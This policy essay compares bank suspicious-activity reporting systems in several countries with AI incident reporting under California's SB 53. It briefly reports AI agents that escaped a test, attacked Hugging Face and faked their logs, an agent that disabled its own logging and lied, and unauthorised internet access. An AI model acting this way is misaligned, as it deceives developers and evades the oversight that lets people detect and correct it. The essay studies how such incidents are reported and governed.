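For *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies, including the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration. About 57% replied. The 72% estimate applies to those who had conducted investigations between 2015 and 2018. The survey covered all the reports that banks file under the Bank Secrecy Act, including the automatic ones about large cash transactions,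 so it does not measure SARs alone.

At least 74% of the people who used the reports said they had no other source for the information, or only a less efficient one. Without a SAR, an investigator may need surveillance or informants to learn which banks a suspect uses, and then a subpoena for each bank's records. This can take weeks or months. A SAR names the bank, which must hand over the supporting documents on request.

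Some of the survey's most impressive results use lenient measures. For example, 93% of those who used the reports to start investigations found relevant ones "almost always, frequently, or occasionally", so the figure includes investigators who found them only occasionally. Investigators also get the reports free, whereas the 19 banks in the other survey spent about $2.4 billion on compliance. Neither group is well placed to judge whether the reports are worth what they cost.

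The 96% of SARs that drew no follow-up may still have been useful. According to FinCEN, law enforcement agencies had viewed at least 60% of all SARs by December 2019. The FBI copies FinCEN's database into its own system, where software searches every report. Once a month, the FBI also looks for reports relevant to open cases and emails them to the agents in charge. A SAR that interested nobody at first may matter years later, when its subject becomes a suspect in something else.

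A report that someone viewed was not necessarily useful to them, because a search for a common name may bring up dozens of irrelevant SARs. GAO found that agencies using FinCEN's search portal had opened only about 5.4% of the cash transaction reports that institutions filed from 2014 to 2023. Banks must file those reports whether or not the transaction looks odd. The two percentages come from different counts, but the gap is large enough to suggest that investigators get more from reports that involve some judgement.

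The share of investigations that involve a SAR, which supporters of the system often cite, can be high even if investigators use almost none of the SARs filed. In fiscal year 2025, nearly 80% of investigations by the criminal branch of the US tax agency had SARs about the main subject, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations*. American institutions filed 4.7 million SARs in fiscal year 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). If an agency had 1,000 investigations and used five SARs in each of 800 of them, it would have used 4,000 SARs, fewer than one in a thousand of those filed.

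The 80% also includes cases in which agents found the SAR after opening the investigation. Only 11.7% of the tax agency's investigations began with a bank filing of any kind. Bank reports seem to add to investigations much more often than they start them.

### Counting arrests

Results in court are even harder to trace back to a report. *Anti-money laundering* (2019), by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, gives two very different counts. An association of lawyers noted that firms had filed 634,113 reports between October 2015 and March 2017 and the NCA had identified arrests in only 36 cases. The FATF credited SARs with contributing to about 7,900 investigations, 2,000 prosecutions and 1,400 convictions a year. The lawyers' figure seems to cover only cases in which the NCA had refused to let a transaction go ahead, while the FATF's includes any contribution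 to a money laundering case.

Secrecy makes it harder to count how often reports are useful. An investigator may use a SAR to find a suspect's bank accounts, obtain the account records and pass only those records to the prosecutor. Officials told GAO that prosecutors may therefore not know that a SAR was used, which could help explain why only 44% of the people who worked on prosecutions said they used bank reports. A count of arrests also misses the use of reports to clear people. In GAO's survey, 61% of those who used bank reports in investigations had at least occasionally found one that helped to rule out a suspect or narrow the inquiry.

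### What the Law Commission found when it read the reports

The Law Commission's staff also read a sample of reports, and described their analysis as the first independent one of its kind in Britain. Their main sample was 536 requests for consent, which are SARs in which a firm asks the NCA whether it may proceed with a suspicious transaction. These came from five whole days, one for each day of the working week. The NCA's intelligence unit also picked 100 ordinary SARs at random and gave them to the staff.

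The readers checked whether each report met the *Da Silva* test, which requires a more than fanciful possibility of crime, and whether it gave any objective reason for the suspicion.

| | Requests for consent | Ordinary SARs |
|---|---|---|
| Did not meet the *Da Silva* test | 15% | 13% |
| Gave at least one objective reason | 53% | 32% |
| Involved less than £1,000 | 22% | 9% |

The *Da Silva* test is so easy to meet that 13% is a surprisingly high failure rate. The result in the middle row is worse, as about two-thirds of ordinary SARs gave no objective reason for suspicion. With a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 77%. Those firms may have been obeying the law, since *Da Silva* does not require reasonable grounds for a suspicion. But an investigator learns little from such a report except that someone was suspicious.

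The readers were a lawyer and research assistants, and the Law Commission acknowledged that it did not have police views on the same reports. A poorly argued SAR might still contain a phone number that a detective needs. The study is therefore a better measure of how well firms explain their suspicions than of how much their reports help the police. The Law Commission recommended repeating the study regularly on a larger scale, and thought that law enforcement should grade the reports too.

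### What makes a report good?

A poor narrative about the florist might be one sentence: "Customer's cash activity is inconsistent with profile." That is true, but it would fit thousands of other customers. A good narrative would compare the owner's usual deposits with the nine recent ones, giving dates, amounts and branches, and name the company abroad that received most of the money. It would also include the owner's question to the cashier. A stranger could then see what happened and why the bank thought it was suspicious.

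The report also needs identifiers, details that let an investigator match it with other records. The Law Commission looked for phone numbers, home and business addresses, email addresses, passport numbers, vehicles, IP addresses, and the names of people the subject dealt with. A name alone is often not enough, because many people share it. A report with identifiers can be valuable even if it is weakly argued, because investigators can find it in later searches.

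The Law Commission found some reports so brief that they left out essential facts, and others so long that irrelevant material hid the essential facts. AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence unit, also regulates the banks. Its guide, *Suspicious Matter Reporting* (2025), advises using simple language and putting factual descriptions under logical headings. AUSTRAC also asks banks to stop writing in capital letters, which are harder for analysts to read and make it harder for software to pick out the names of people and companies.

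Shared vocabulary matters for the same reason. Until 2018 the American SAR form had no category for human trafficking, so investigators had to search the narratives for keywords, but banks used different words for the same thing. Only 27% of the people in GAO's survey who worked on trafficking had used bank reports for it, compared with 86% of those who worked on money laundering. Lack of familiarity with the reports may explain part of the gap, but the database probably also held useful SARs that investigators couldn't find.

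### Why banks seldom learn whether a report helped

A bank could write more useful reports if it knew which of its past ones had helped. For the bank to find out, the investigator would have to record that a SAR had been useful, the investigator's agency would have to tell FinCEN, and FinCEN would have to tell the bank. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies mostly do not track how useful the reports are, so FinCEN has little to pass on.

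Britain has had the same problem. The criminologist Michael Levi and two former detective superintendents told the Law Commission that the National Crime Agency (NCA) had not adequately told firms about excellent results from some suspicious activity reports, and that the 76 other agencies that use the reports had not adequately told the NCA. They thought the government should spend money on explaining the reports' known value before it considered reducing the number filed.

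Congress has since required the US Justice Department to submit annual summary statistics on how agencies use the reports, according to an update to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act*, an earlier review. National statistics may reassure banks that somebody reads the reports, but the Ohio bank can't learn from them whether its narrative about the florist was any good. Without that feedback, a bank learns mainly from its examiners, who can see whether a report is complete and on time but seldom whether it led to anything.

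Feedback should be much easier to give on AI incidents than on banks' suspicious activity reports, because a state that receives a few hundred reports a year could reply to each one. SB 53 requires only an annual anonymised summary. A company that reported an agent's unauthorised internet access would learn more from being told that two other developers had seen the same thing, if the agency could do so without identifying them.

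### Reports drafted by AI

Banks have used machine learning for years to flag transactions. After a transaction is flagged, a drafting system gathers the alert, the account history and the customer's details, and uses a language model to turn them into a narrative for an investigator to check. According to The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it with AI-generated suspicious activity*, banks turned to language models in earnest only from about 2023, hoping to cut costs.

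It is unclear how much time this saves. FinCEN has estimated that a SAR takes 1.98 hours, while a Bank Policy Institute survey put it at 21.41 hours, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. The institute divided the relevant staff's total hours by the number of SARs filed, so its figure includes time spent on alerts that didn't lead to a SAR. Its earlier survey found about 25 alerts for every SAR. Software that only writes narratives would probably save a small part of the 21 hours, but software that also investigates alerts could save much more.

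These systems could fix some of the faults the Law Commission found. For example, they can fill in the phone number every time and put the deposits in order, but they cannot supply a reason for suspicion that nobody had. A system with access only to the florist's account could write a fluent page about nine deposits and leave out the cashier's recollection, which was the best evidence. Fluent writing also makes weak reports harder to spot, because a careful narrative no longer shows that a person spent time on the case.

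In December 2025 The Decoder reported that AUSTRAC officials had met several banks to urge more careful use of AI, and had reportedly reprimanded one major bank in private. Katie Miller, AUSTRAC's deputy chief executive, did not want a flood of "low-quality" computer-generated reports, full of data but with little intelligence value. Miller warned that banks might send large numbers of reports simply to avoid penalties. This was a future risk more than current practice in Australia, since Miller also said that banks were leaning towards fewer and better reports.

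In *More SARs, not better ones*, an article for the Thomson Reuters Institute, Butler expects AI agents to increase filing dramatically. Some businesses, however, file too few reports. AUSTRAC found that 98% of Australian wealth management businesses filed none in 2025, and cheap drafting software might help some of them start.

AI companies will presumably use their own models to write incident reports, and sometimes they will have little choice. For example, nobody could read everything that hundreds of agents did during the attack on Hugging Face. But those agents had faked parts of their activity logs, and a model that summarises such logs may repeat the false entries. It might also play down a failure by a model much like itself. A company that uses AI to write reports should state which parts a model wrote, and keep the original logs so that somebody else can check the report against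 them.

### What should an AI incident report contain?

Suppose a company reports the programming agent that switched off its own logging and then lied about it. The company could supply all four items SB 53 requires by giving the date, quoting the legal definition, describing the event in one sentence, and saying that it happened during internal use.

An official who read this would not know which model was involved, whether customers were using it, who had given the agent permission to change the logging, or whether the same thing had happened before. The company must explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, but that explanation is mainly legal, whereas a bank's reason for suspicion consists of facts that an investigator can check.

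*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, July 2026) proposed a much fuller reporting template and guidelines on what companies should record.

| What an investigator needs | SB 53 report | July 2026 template |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Date of the incident | Start, detection and end dates |
| What happened | Short, plain statement | What the system did, separate from suspected causes |
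| Model version | Not required | Name and version |
| Permissions | Not required | Level of autonomy, and connections to outside tools |
| Safeguards | Not required | Known limitations and safeguards |
| Logs | Not required | Not requested, but the guidelines tell companies to keep them |
| Earlier warnings | Not required | No specific question |

The template lets the reporter mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, which makes it easier to report early without pretending to be certain. Each incident gets an identification number, so the company can send a short initial report and link later ones to it. SB 53 already allows amended reports, and California could adopt this part of the template without much more work for companies.

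The two missing items at the bottom of the table would have been among the most useful in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity about two months before the attack. A form with the question "Has anything similar happened before, even if you treated it as a bug?" would have prompted the company to look for such episodes and mention them. The form should also have a field for how the company discovered the incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. An investigator would want to know why the monitors missed an incident that a person reported.

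A first report doesn't need to include all the logs, which may be enormous and contain customers' private data. It could list the logs that exist and commit the company to keeping them, much as a bank keeps the documents behind a SAR. Under the guidelines, companies should log the system's inputs and outputs, its settings, and changes to its tools and safety measures, and should store the logs in a way that reveals tampering. This last requirement is essential for agents that can edit files.

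The template also needs some changes for incidents inside AI companies. Sidhu and colleagues wrote mainly about systems already in use, and their discussion of monitoring leaves out testing before release, which is when OpenAI's agents got loose. The template has a field for the type of harm but no option for a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. A company whose model weights were stolen with no further consequences would have to choose "other".

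Reports about dangerous users need different details, closer to those in a SAR: the user's name, location and phone number, linked accounts, the relevant messages and the reason for concern. In the Tumbler Ridge case, such details might have helped someone connect the banned account with the second one. Speed matters more than it does for banks, because a warning about a planned shooting may be worthless after three weeks, while a SAR can still help a money laundering investigation three years later. If the police followed up only 4% of such warnings, being able to search the rest in a database later would not make up for the delay.

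## Can the authority deal with the reports it receives?

Financial intelligence units receive far more reports than their staff could study one by one. American businesses filed 4.8 million SARs in the year to September 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), up from 4.3 million three years earlier. The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes* put the British total at 866,616 in the year to March 2025, or about 3,500 per working day. In Germany the number rose by 41% in 2025, according to PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025*. FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review* (2026) gives a Dutch total of over 3 million.

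| Country | Received in the latest year | Change on the year before | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.8 million SARs | Up 2% | Investigators search a database |
| Britain | 866,616 SARs | Down 0.6% | Officials must answer those that ask permission for a transaction |
| Germany | 374,693 reports | Up 41% | The unit filters them and passes on analyses |
| Netherlands | 3,055,362 "unusual" transactions | Down 12% | The unit declares some of them suspicious |

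The Dutch count individual transactions, whereas Germany's 374,693 reports covered about 3.2 million transactions, so the two countries receive roughly the same amount of material. A Dutch bank that finds 100 payments in one fraud can report them together or separately. A single instruction can also raise totals sharply. When the Dutch central bank told credit card companies to report every kind of fraud, including old cases, their reports rose from 10,771 in 2023 to over 420,000 in 2024.

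The Dutch unit had the equivalent of 114 full-time staff at the end of 2025. If they did nothing else, each would have to read about 120 transactions every working day. The German unit is much larger. It had 554 permanent employees and more than 200 temporary helpers at the end of 2023, according to *Die Personalausstattung der Geldwäscheaufsicht in Deutschland* (2026), a paper by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service.

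### America's searchable database

FinCEN leaves most of the reading to other agencies. In the 2025 fiscal year, 464 law enforcement, regulatory and national security agencies could search its database. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024) counted over 25,000 people with access. In 2025, the agencies ran about 2.5 million searches through FinCEN's own tool. Federal agencies that have connected the database to their own systems ran another 61 million, presumably because software was checking long lists of names. FinCEN sent out about 540 analytical reports that year, one for every 9,000 or so SARs.

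This arrangement lets a detective in Ohio find the SAR about the florist even when FinCEN is short of analysts. But no particular person is responsible for noticing the SAR when it arrives. Some agencies try to look at new reports anyway. Maisha Horton, a senior investigator at the US tax agency, says in *SAR Quality Over Quantity* (2026), by the law firm Adams & Reese, that her colleagues in large districts download thousands of SARs a month and have to sort them quickly. "If everything is important, then nothing is important," she said. She advises banks to repeat account numbers in the narrative because investigators often search its text.

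When hours matter, FinCEN uses its Rapid Response Program rather than relying on searches. If someone has just lost money to an online fraud, FinCEN asks foreign intelligence units to help stop the money before it disappears. The programme handled 392 referrals in the 2025 fiscal year, involving about $363 million, and foreign partners froze half of that.

### The Dutch let the state decide what is suspicious

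Dutch firms report "unusual" transactions, and the state then decides which of them are suspicious. Fixed rules produced 60% of the reports in 2025. Under one of these rules, a firm must report any credit card payment above €15,000, whatever it thinks of the customer. Firms file the other reports because they suspect a crime, and they have to explain why.

The unit declared 92,043 transactions suspicious that year and gave them to investigators in 15,068 files. Those transactions equal about 3% of the number it received that year, though some may have arrived in earlier years. Just over half concerned people whom investigators had already registered as suspects, and the unit can find those by matching names. Most of the rest came from the unit's own investigations, which take more work. A case may involve anywhere from one transaction to thousands.

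Reports based on a firm's own suspicion were much more likely to reach investigators. They made up 40% of the reports the unit received but about 87% of those it declared suspicious. On these figures, roughly one in 15 of them reached investigators, compared with one in 150 of the reports that a fixed rule required. GAO's figures for the United States are consistent with this, since agencies there opened few of the automatic reports on large cash transactions.

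The Dutch system requires less of firms, which only have to notice that something is out of the ordinary. They should therefore be less tempted to agonise over borderline cases or hire lawyers to assess them. But the state has to store a lot of information about people who have done nothing wrong. In 2025, 51% of the transactions didn't even have a direct Dutch sender or recipient, often because a payment company in the Netherlands had handled a purchase between two other countries. FIU-the Netherlands passes these on to the countries concerned. It expects new EU rules to change the Dutch reporting duty in July 2027.

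An AI law could borrow the idea of fixed rules for self-reports. A company might have to report whenever an agent reached the internet without permission, and officials would decide whether it amounted to an incident. Under such a rule, OpenAI's lawyers would not have had to decide whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been "deceptive". But officials would need to understand agents well enough to make that decision.

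### How Germany lost track of 289,823 reports

The German unit also chooses centrally which reports to pass on. In 2017 the government moved it from the federal police to the customs service, with 100 posts. According to the parliamentary group of Die Linke, a left-wing party, many reports came in by fax until 2020 because the online portal was missing or unreliable.

At the start of 2020, the unit began to filter reports by risk. Analysts were supposed to fully examine the reports that the filter marked as valuable. The number of reports more than doubled between 2020 and 2021 and reached 337,186 in 2022, according to Compliance Praxis' *FIU-Jahresbericht 2022* (2024).

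Most of what the public knows about the resulting backlog comes from *Missstände bei der Financial Intelligence Unit*, the federal government's April 2023 written answer to opposition questions. According to the questions, the finance minister, Olaf Scholz, assured a parliamentary committee in September 2021 that the unit had no backlog. In October 2022 the ministry told the committee about 100,963 reports that the filter had marked as relevant but analysts had not finished processing. In February 2023 it disclosed another 188,860 whose final status was unclear.

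The government mainly blamed poor internal monitoring. The unit's leaders had left the heads of its operational sections to manage the whole workload and did not track what remained unfinished, so the backlog grew unnoticed for two years. The ministry relied on the unit's regular updates, which gave no sign of trouble.

Lack of staff probably mattered too, but it doesn't seem to explain everything. The unit had 528 employees at the end of 2022 and received about 640 reports per employee that year, or three per working day. Not all of those employees were analysts, and some reports cover many transactions. Even so, a unit with that ratio could at least have counted the reports it hadn't finished. It had also been using machine learning to help sort reports since late 2020, but faster sorting doesn't help much if the selected reports then wait for a person to review them.

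To clear the backlog, the unit borrowed 236 people from other parts of the customs service and gave them between 2.5 and 4.5 days of training. They worked alongside 82 of its own staff. The unit chose 58,288 of the 289,823 reports for deeper analysis, about a fifth, and planned to finish by May 2023. The government refused to say how the unit had chosen the reports, arguing that criminals could learn to avoid the unit's filters.

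The unit said it had no reason to think the backlog had weakened the fight against money laundering. This is hard to check, because four-fifths of the reports never received the deeper analysis. The evidence about delay is better. Between January 2020 and November 2022 the unit received 4,709 unsolicited tips, known as spontaneous information, and by March 2023 it had forwarded 837 of them to law enforcement. In 721 of those cases, forwarding took more than 30 days.

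The ministry has since told the unit to start the final analysis on the same day for every report that passes the filter. A new head took over in July 2023 and called 2022 a difficult year in FIU Deutschland's *Jahresbericht 2022*. The government also proposed a law to authorise filtering by risk. Critics in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, said the bill would legitimise after the fact what the unit had been doing without a legal basis since 2020. Germany has meanwhile moved some way towards the American system by letting police and customs authorities search the unit's data directly, and 12 of them could do so by April 2023.

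It is still difficult to tell from outside how well the unit is coping. In 2025 it received 41% more reports but passed on 24% fewer analyses (67,024). The unit says it is focusing on riskier and more complex cases. That may well be true, but the figures would look similar if it were falling behind again. PayTechLaw notes that the unit's annual report contains no information on delays or capacity shortages.

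The unit said the backlog did not affect terrorism cases or reports with a legal deadline. This suggests that a deadline can protect urgent reports even in a badly run office. Britain uses such a deadline on a large scale.

### When a report stops a payment

Suppose the florist banks in Leeds and asks to send £60,000 abroad. If the bank suspects the money comes from crime and sends it anyway, it may be committing a laundering offence. It can protect itself by filing a SAR that asks the NCA for a defence against money laundering under sections 335 and 336 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, but the payment then has to wait.

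Under section 335, the NCA has seven working days to refuse a bank's request. If it refuses, the bank must wait up to 31 more days, during which investigators can ask a court to freeze the money, and a court can extend the wait. If the NCA doesn't reply within the seven days, the bank may go ahead, so a request that no official reviews in time is in effect granted.

British firms made 57,666 of these requests in the year to March 2025, about one for every 15 SARs. According to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026), the unit took 2.8 days on average to decide, well within the limit. Its refusals stopped people from moving a record £382.6 million.

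The deadline might require dozens of full-time staff. With 250 working days in a year, 57,666 requests come to about 231 a day. If each takes one hour and an official works seven hours a day, the unit needs 33 people who do nothing else. If each takes three hours, it needs 99. These people can't postpone the requests during a busy week, although they could postpone ordinary SARs.

Requests were once much more common. They peaked at about 105,000 in the year to March 2021, according to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*. Handling that many at an hour each would have taken 60 people. The unit attributes part of the fall to a change in the law. A bank can let a transaction below a certain sum proceed without asking, and the government raised this limit from £250 to £1,000 in 2023 and to £3,000 in July 2025.

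The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024* credits the 2023 change with reducing requests without any marked effect on the amount of money denied to suspects. But the NCA is judging a reform that made its own work easier. At the same time, a new levy on businesses paid for nearly 400 extra investigators, analysts and other specialists across British law enforcement, who may account for some of the record sum. Still, very small payments, which made up over a fifth of the Law Commission's sample, plausibly took up a lot of time and yielded little.

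A similar procedure might suit an AI company that has lost control of an agent during a test. The company would report the incident and pause the test, and could restart it after seven working days unless the authority objected. If companies filed 400 such reports a year, officials would have about 11 open at any time, which seems manageable. The danger is that an authority without the expertise to object would let the time run out. Its silence would count as permission, and the company could later tell a court that the state had raised no objection.

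### Who reads reports about AI?

California's reporting portal is on the website of the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, which is part of Cal OES. That is a sensible place to send reports of stolen model weights, but cybersecurity specialists may not know how to assess a report of an AI agent lying to its developer. The portal's page doesn't show how many people read the reports or how many reports have arrived. The first annual summary is not due until 2027.

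Cal OES also has weak powers to follow up. It can ask a company for more detail, but unlike FinCEN, it has no right under the reporting law to see the records behind a report.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, argues that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It treats how the state should sort that information as an open question. Hiring people for this work may be hard, because the state is competing for experts with the companies that will send it reports. Since the report was finished, one of its 13 authors has joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has gone to OpenAI.

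The European Union's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, is in a stronger legal position. Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act let the Commission demand documents from the maker of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model. An official who receives a two-line report can therefore require the company to provide more information.

The duty to report has not begun in New York or Illinois, so neither state has had to handle a mandatory incident report. New York's new office will at least work alongside experienced bank supervisors, whereas neither of the two Illinois agencies that will receive reports specialises in AI.

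Most other countries have less than this. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed how ready 24 countries were to deal with advanced AI as of August 31, 2026. Fewer than 30% of them, or at most seven, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment used only public information, so it may have missed arrangements that governments keep private.

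### Near misses need readers

The number of staff an AI authority needs depends mostly on whether it receives self-reports, user reports or both. The estimates below are only illustrations, because nobody knows how many reports a wider duty would produce.

For self-reports, suppose that five companies each report 80 incidents a year, as in the earlier example, and that these include near misses. An expert might need two days for each of the 400 reports, to read it, question the company's engineers and look at some of the logs. That makes 800 days of work, which four people could do in a year. If each report took a week, the authority would need about nine people.

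A searchable database would add little here, because a small team can remember most of 400 cases. The team does need enough technical knowledge to see when two differently worded reports describe the same weakness. One company might write that an agent "used a misconfigured proxy", and another that its test environment "had unexpected network access". A keyword search would miss the connection, but somebody who had read both reports and spoken to both companies might notice it and warn the other three.

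The reports would arrive in bursts. A new kind of agent might cause 30 near misses in a fortnight, just when the authority most needs to understand what is happening. Rather than borrow staff, as the German unit did, an AI authority would do better to have a few more experts than it normally needs, because a few days of training will not teach a customs officer to read an agent's logs. It should also publish how many reports it has not yet read, which takes almost no effort and would have exposed the German backlog much sooner.

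If California, New York, Illinois and the EU each examined all 400 reports properly, they would need 16 to 36 experts in total, whereas a shared team would need four to nine.

### User reports need a database and a fast lane

The authority would receive many more reports about dangerous users. If a service with 800 million weekly users reported one in 100,000 of them each week, it would send 8,000 reports a week, or 416,000 a year. That is more than the German unit received from all the country's banks and other businesses in 2025. Even a tenth of those 416,000 reports would be a hundred times the number of near misses in the example above.

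No small team could investigate 8,000 people a week. If officials spent 15 minutes on each report, a first look would take 2,000 hours a week, or about 57 people working 35 hours each. If they also spent three hours on a proper check of the user's history and means for one report in 20, they would need another 34 people. A national unit of about 90 could therefore keep up with one company if its staff were willing to work nights and weekends, but a local police force could not.

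Language models could do much of the first reading, and they are now good enough that an authority should consider using them. But people would still have to review the 400 reports a week that the models selected. The authority would also have to decide how far to trust a model made by one of the companies whose users and products the reports describe.

The rest of the reports should go into a database. A single violent conversation may mean nothing, but it is more worrying if another company reported the same person a month earlier. Investigators could also search the database for people they were already worried about, as American agents do with SARs.

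Most of the people in such a database would be harmless, so the database should not keep their details forever. German law sets a useful limit by requiring the country's financial intelligence unit to delete a report after three years if it has not passed the report to another authority. Three years would have been more than enough in the Tumbler Ridge case, where the killings came eight months after OpenAI's decision.

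But a database doesn't help if an attack is a few days away and nobody has searched for the attacker's name. The most alarming reports need something like the British deadline or FinCEN's Rapid Response Program, with an official who has to look at them within hours. This works only if companies mark few reports as urgent, because if they marked all 8,000, officials would again have to sort through every one.

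## Does making one officer personally liable improve reporting?

Regulators can punish a designated officer as well as the bank. Supporters of personal liability think it gives the officer a reason to stand up to colleagues who want to keep a profitable customer. Critics think it makes officers report everything, discourages good people from taking the job and gives the board somebody to blame. There seems to be no study that isolates the effect of personal liability on reporting, so most of the evidence comes from the cases of particular officers.

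### What an officer risks

A British nominated officer who fails to pass on a suspicion to the NCA when required can go to prison for up to five years, as can the cashier who tells nobody. Action by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, is a more common threat. Under Britain's senior managers regime, a bank's money laundering reporting officer needs the FCA's approval to hold the post. The FCA can ban the officer from such work and impose an unlimited fine.

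In the United States, FinCEN can fine individuals for "willful" violations. In a civil case, the government doesn't have to show that the person knew they were breaking the law. Reckless disregard or wilful blindness is enough, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), its settlement with the broker Canaccord Genuity. The basic maximum is $25,000 per violation before adjusting for inflation, but each day of a defective programme can count as a separate violation, so a full year could in theory cost an officer over $9 million. For a criminal violation, the maximum is five years in prison, or ten if it formed part of a wider pattern of illegal activity.

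The OCC, which supervises national banks, can also end a career by issuing an order that prohibits a director, officer, employee or controlling shareholder from taking part in a bank's affairs (OCC, 2024).

New York's Department of Financial Services also requires each bank or money transmitter it regulates to certify by April 15 each year that its monitoring complies with the state's rules, through either a board resolution or a senior officer's finding. The department's 2015 draft would have exposed officers to criminal penalties for incorrect certifications, but the department dropped those penalties from the final rule.

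### Two officers who had the power to act

Thomas Haider was the chief compliance officer of MoneyGram, whose customers send money from one outlet to another. Fraudsters were tricking people into sending them money, and some of the outlets were helping. In April 2007 the company's fraud department gave Haider and other managers spreadsheets on 49 Canadian outlets. Those outlets had accounted for about 58% of all reported fraud on MoneyGram transfers to Canada over six months, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Settlement Of Bank Secrecy Act Suit* (2017). One man ran four of the outlets, and those four had 150 fraud reports and over $300,000 in losses.

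Haider had the final say over closing outlets, but the sales department objected and he left the vast majority of the 49 open. Sales had also opposed a general policy for disciplining outlets with a lot of fraud, so MoneyGram never adopted one while he worked there. The way Haider organised the compliance programme generally kept the fraud department's figures from the analysts who filed SARs, and MoneyGram filed no SARs on many of the worst outlets.

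FinCEN imposed a $1 million penalty on Haider in 2014, according to Steptoe's *Former MoneyGram CCO Settles with FinCEN and US Attorney's Office*. He settled in 2017 for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at money transmitters. He also admitted the facts above, which were about ten years old by then.

Michael LaFontaine was the chief operational risk officer at U.S. Bank. The bank's software flagged suspicious transactions, but the bank capped the number of alerts, partly to match the number of staff available to review them. It kept inappropriate caps in place for at least five years. Two subordinates told LaFontaine that the caps made the system inadequate, and internal memos contained warnings that the anti-money-laundering staff were "stretched dangerously thin", according to FinCEN. The OCC had also warned the bank several times.

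In March 2020 FinCEN fined LaFontaine $450,000. This was FinCEN's first penalty against a bank compliance officer for failures in a compliance programme, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Imposes Its First Penalty on a Bank Compliance Officer*. The bank had already agreed to pay $613 million to various authorities.

ACFCS, an association of financial crime specialists, reported that some people thought the fine might be illegal. They argued that only the anti-money-laundering officer and the board are responsible for gaps in the programme. This objection seems weak, because FinCEN can penalise individuals who wilfully break the rules, whatever their title. If it could punish only the designated officer, a more senior executive could deny that officer enough staff without risking a penalty.

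### Two officers with too few people

Steven Smith became the money laundering reporting officer at Sonali Bank (UK), a small bank serving the Bangladeshi community, in 2011. He was also its compliance officer and data protection officer, and he took the minutes at board meetings, which could last a full day. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2016), his department was so short of staff that it had reviewed only 17 trade finance files when the bank's procedures required 75, as auditors found in August 2013. He didn't have time to visit the branches.

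The bank sent customers' money abroad through two systems. Smith's daily monitoring reports covered only one of them, but for over three years he assumed they covered both. Staff also sent him very few internal reports. He called this "surprising" in successive annual reports but never looked into it. When a board member asked about it in January 2013, Smith replied that he was content that branch staff understood their responsibilities. An outside reviewer later found that they did not. When the bank reviewed its files, it produced another 243 reports of suspicious activity.

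The FCA accepted that Smith had too much work and too little support from management. It still fined him £17,900 and banned him from compliance and money laundering reporting posts. It listed six things an officer in his position could have done:

- report the problem firmly to senior managers and keep a record
- take it to the board or its committees
- raise it with the auditors
- ask for independent expert advice
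- describe it fully in the annual report
- tell the FCA in confidence

Smith had done none of these properly. In his annual reports for 2011 and 2012, he confirmed that he had appropriate resources. An annual certificate like New York's might not have helped, since he was already signing something similar.

Diane Daly was the chief compliance officer at Canaccord, which traded billions of dollars of penny stocks, very cheap shares that are easy to manipulate. The firm's systems produced more than 150 surveillance reports, most of them daily, and a team of four had to review them. When the three most senior members left, Daly brought in less experienced people and promoted one of them, Nicholas Lorenzo, to run the team. The team passed her two suspicious cases in 2017, one in 2018, four in 2019 and 13 in 2020.

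FINRA, which regulates American brokers, thought Daly should have realized from this near silence that the team wasn't doing its job. In June 2025 it fined her $10,000 and suspended her from anti-money-laundering compliance roles for a year, according to Radical Compliance's *FINRA Sanctions Two Compliance Officers*. Lorenzo received a $5,000 fine and a nine-month suspension, partly for not checking the electronic records that would have shown whether anybody had opened the reports. Neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

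### Was the officer or the budget at fault?

FINRA treated Canaccord mainly as a case of poor supervision by Daly and Lorenzo. Nine months later FinCEN penalised the firm itself, and concluded that "at its core" the problem was a failure to devote adequate resources. FINRA had been warning the firm about its monitoring since 2013. Canaccord had failed to file at least 160 SARs and had left surveillance reports unread for months or years. Both findings can be right, because Daly chose inexperienced people, but somebody also decided that a team of four was enough for a leading trader in penny stocks.

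Radical Compliance argues that regulators almost never punish compliance officers because their managers gave them too few resources. The officers they punish have usually joined in the misconduct or been plainly negligent. Of these four, Smith comes closest to being an exception, but the FCA's main complaint was that he had told the board everything was fine.

TD Bank's guilty plea in October 2024 is clearer evidence that the budget matters. The bank agreed to pay about $3 billion, and FinCEN said the bank had not invested enough time, money or managerial resources in its programme, according to ABA Banking Journal (2024). For part of the period, TD Bank's Bank Secrecy Act officer reported to the board of its American holding company and to the board's audit committee. An officer can therefore have access to the board and still run a programme that doesn't work. Smith, who attended board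 meetings to take the minutes, also had more contact with directors than most officers do.

If TD Bank had replaced its officer and kept the same budget, the new officer would probably have failed too. The OCC instead put pressure on the directors, who control the money. According to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, the board must justify its spending on fixing the problems before the bank pays a dividend or buys back shares. The regulator doesn't have to prove that any director was personally to blame.

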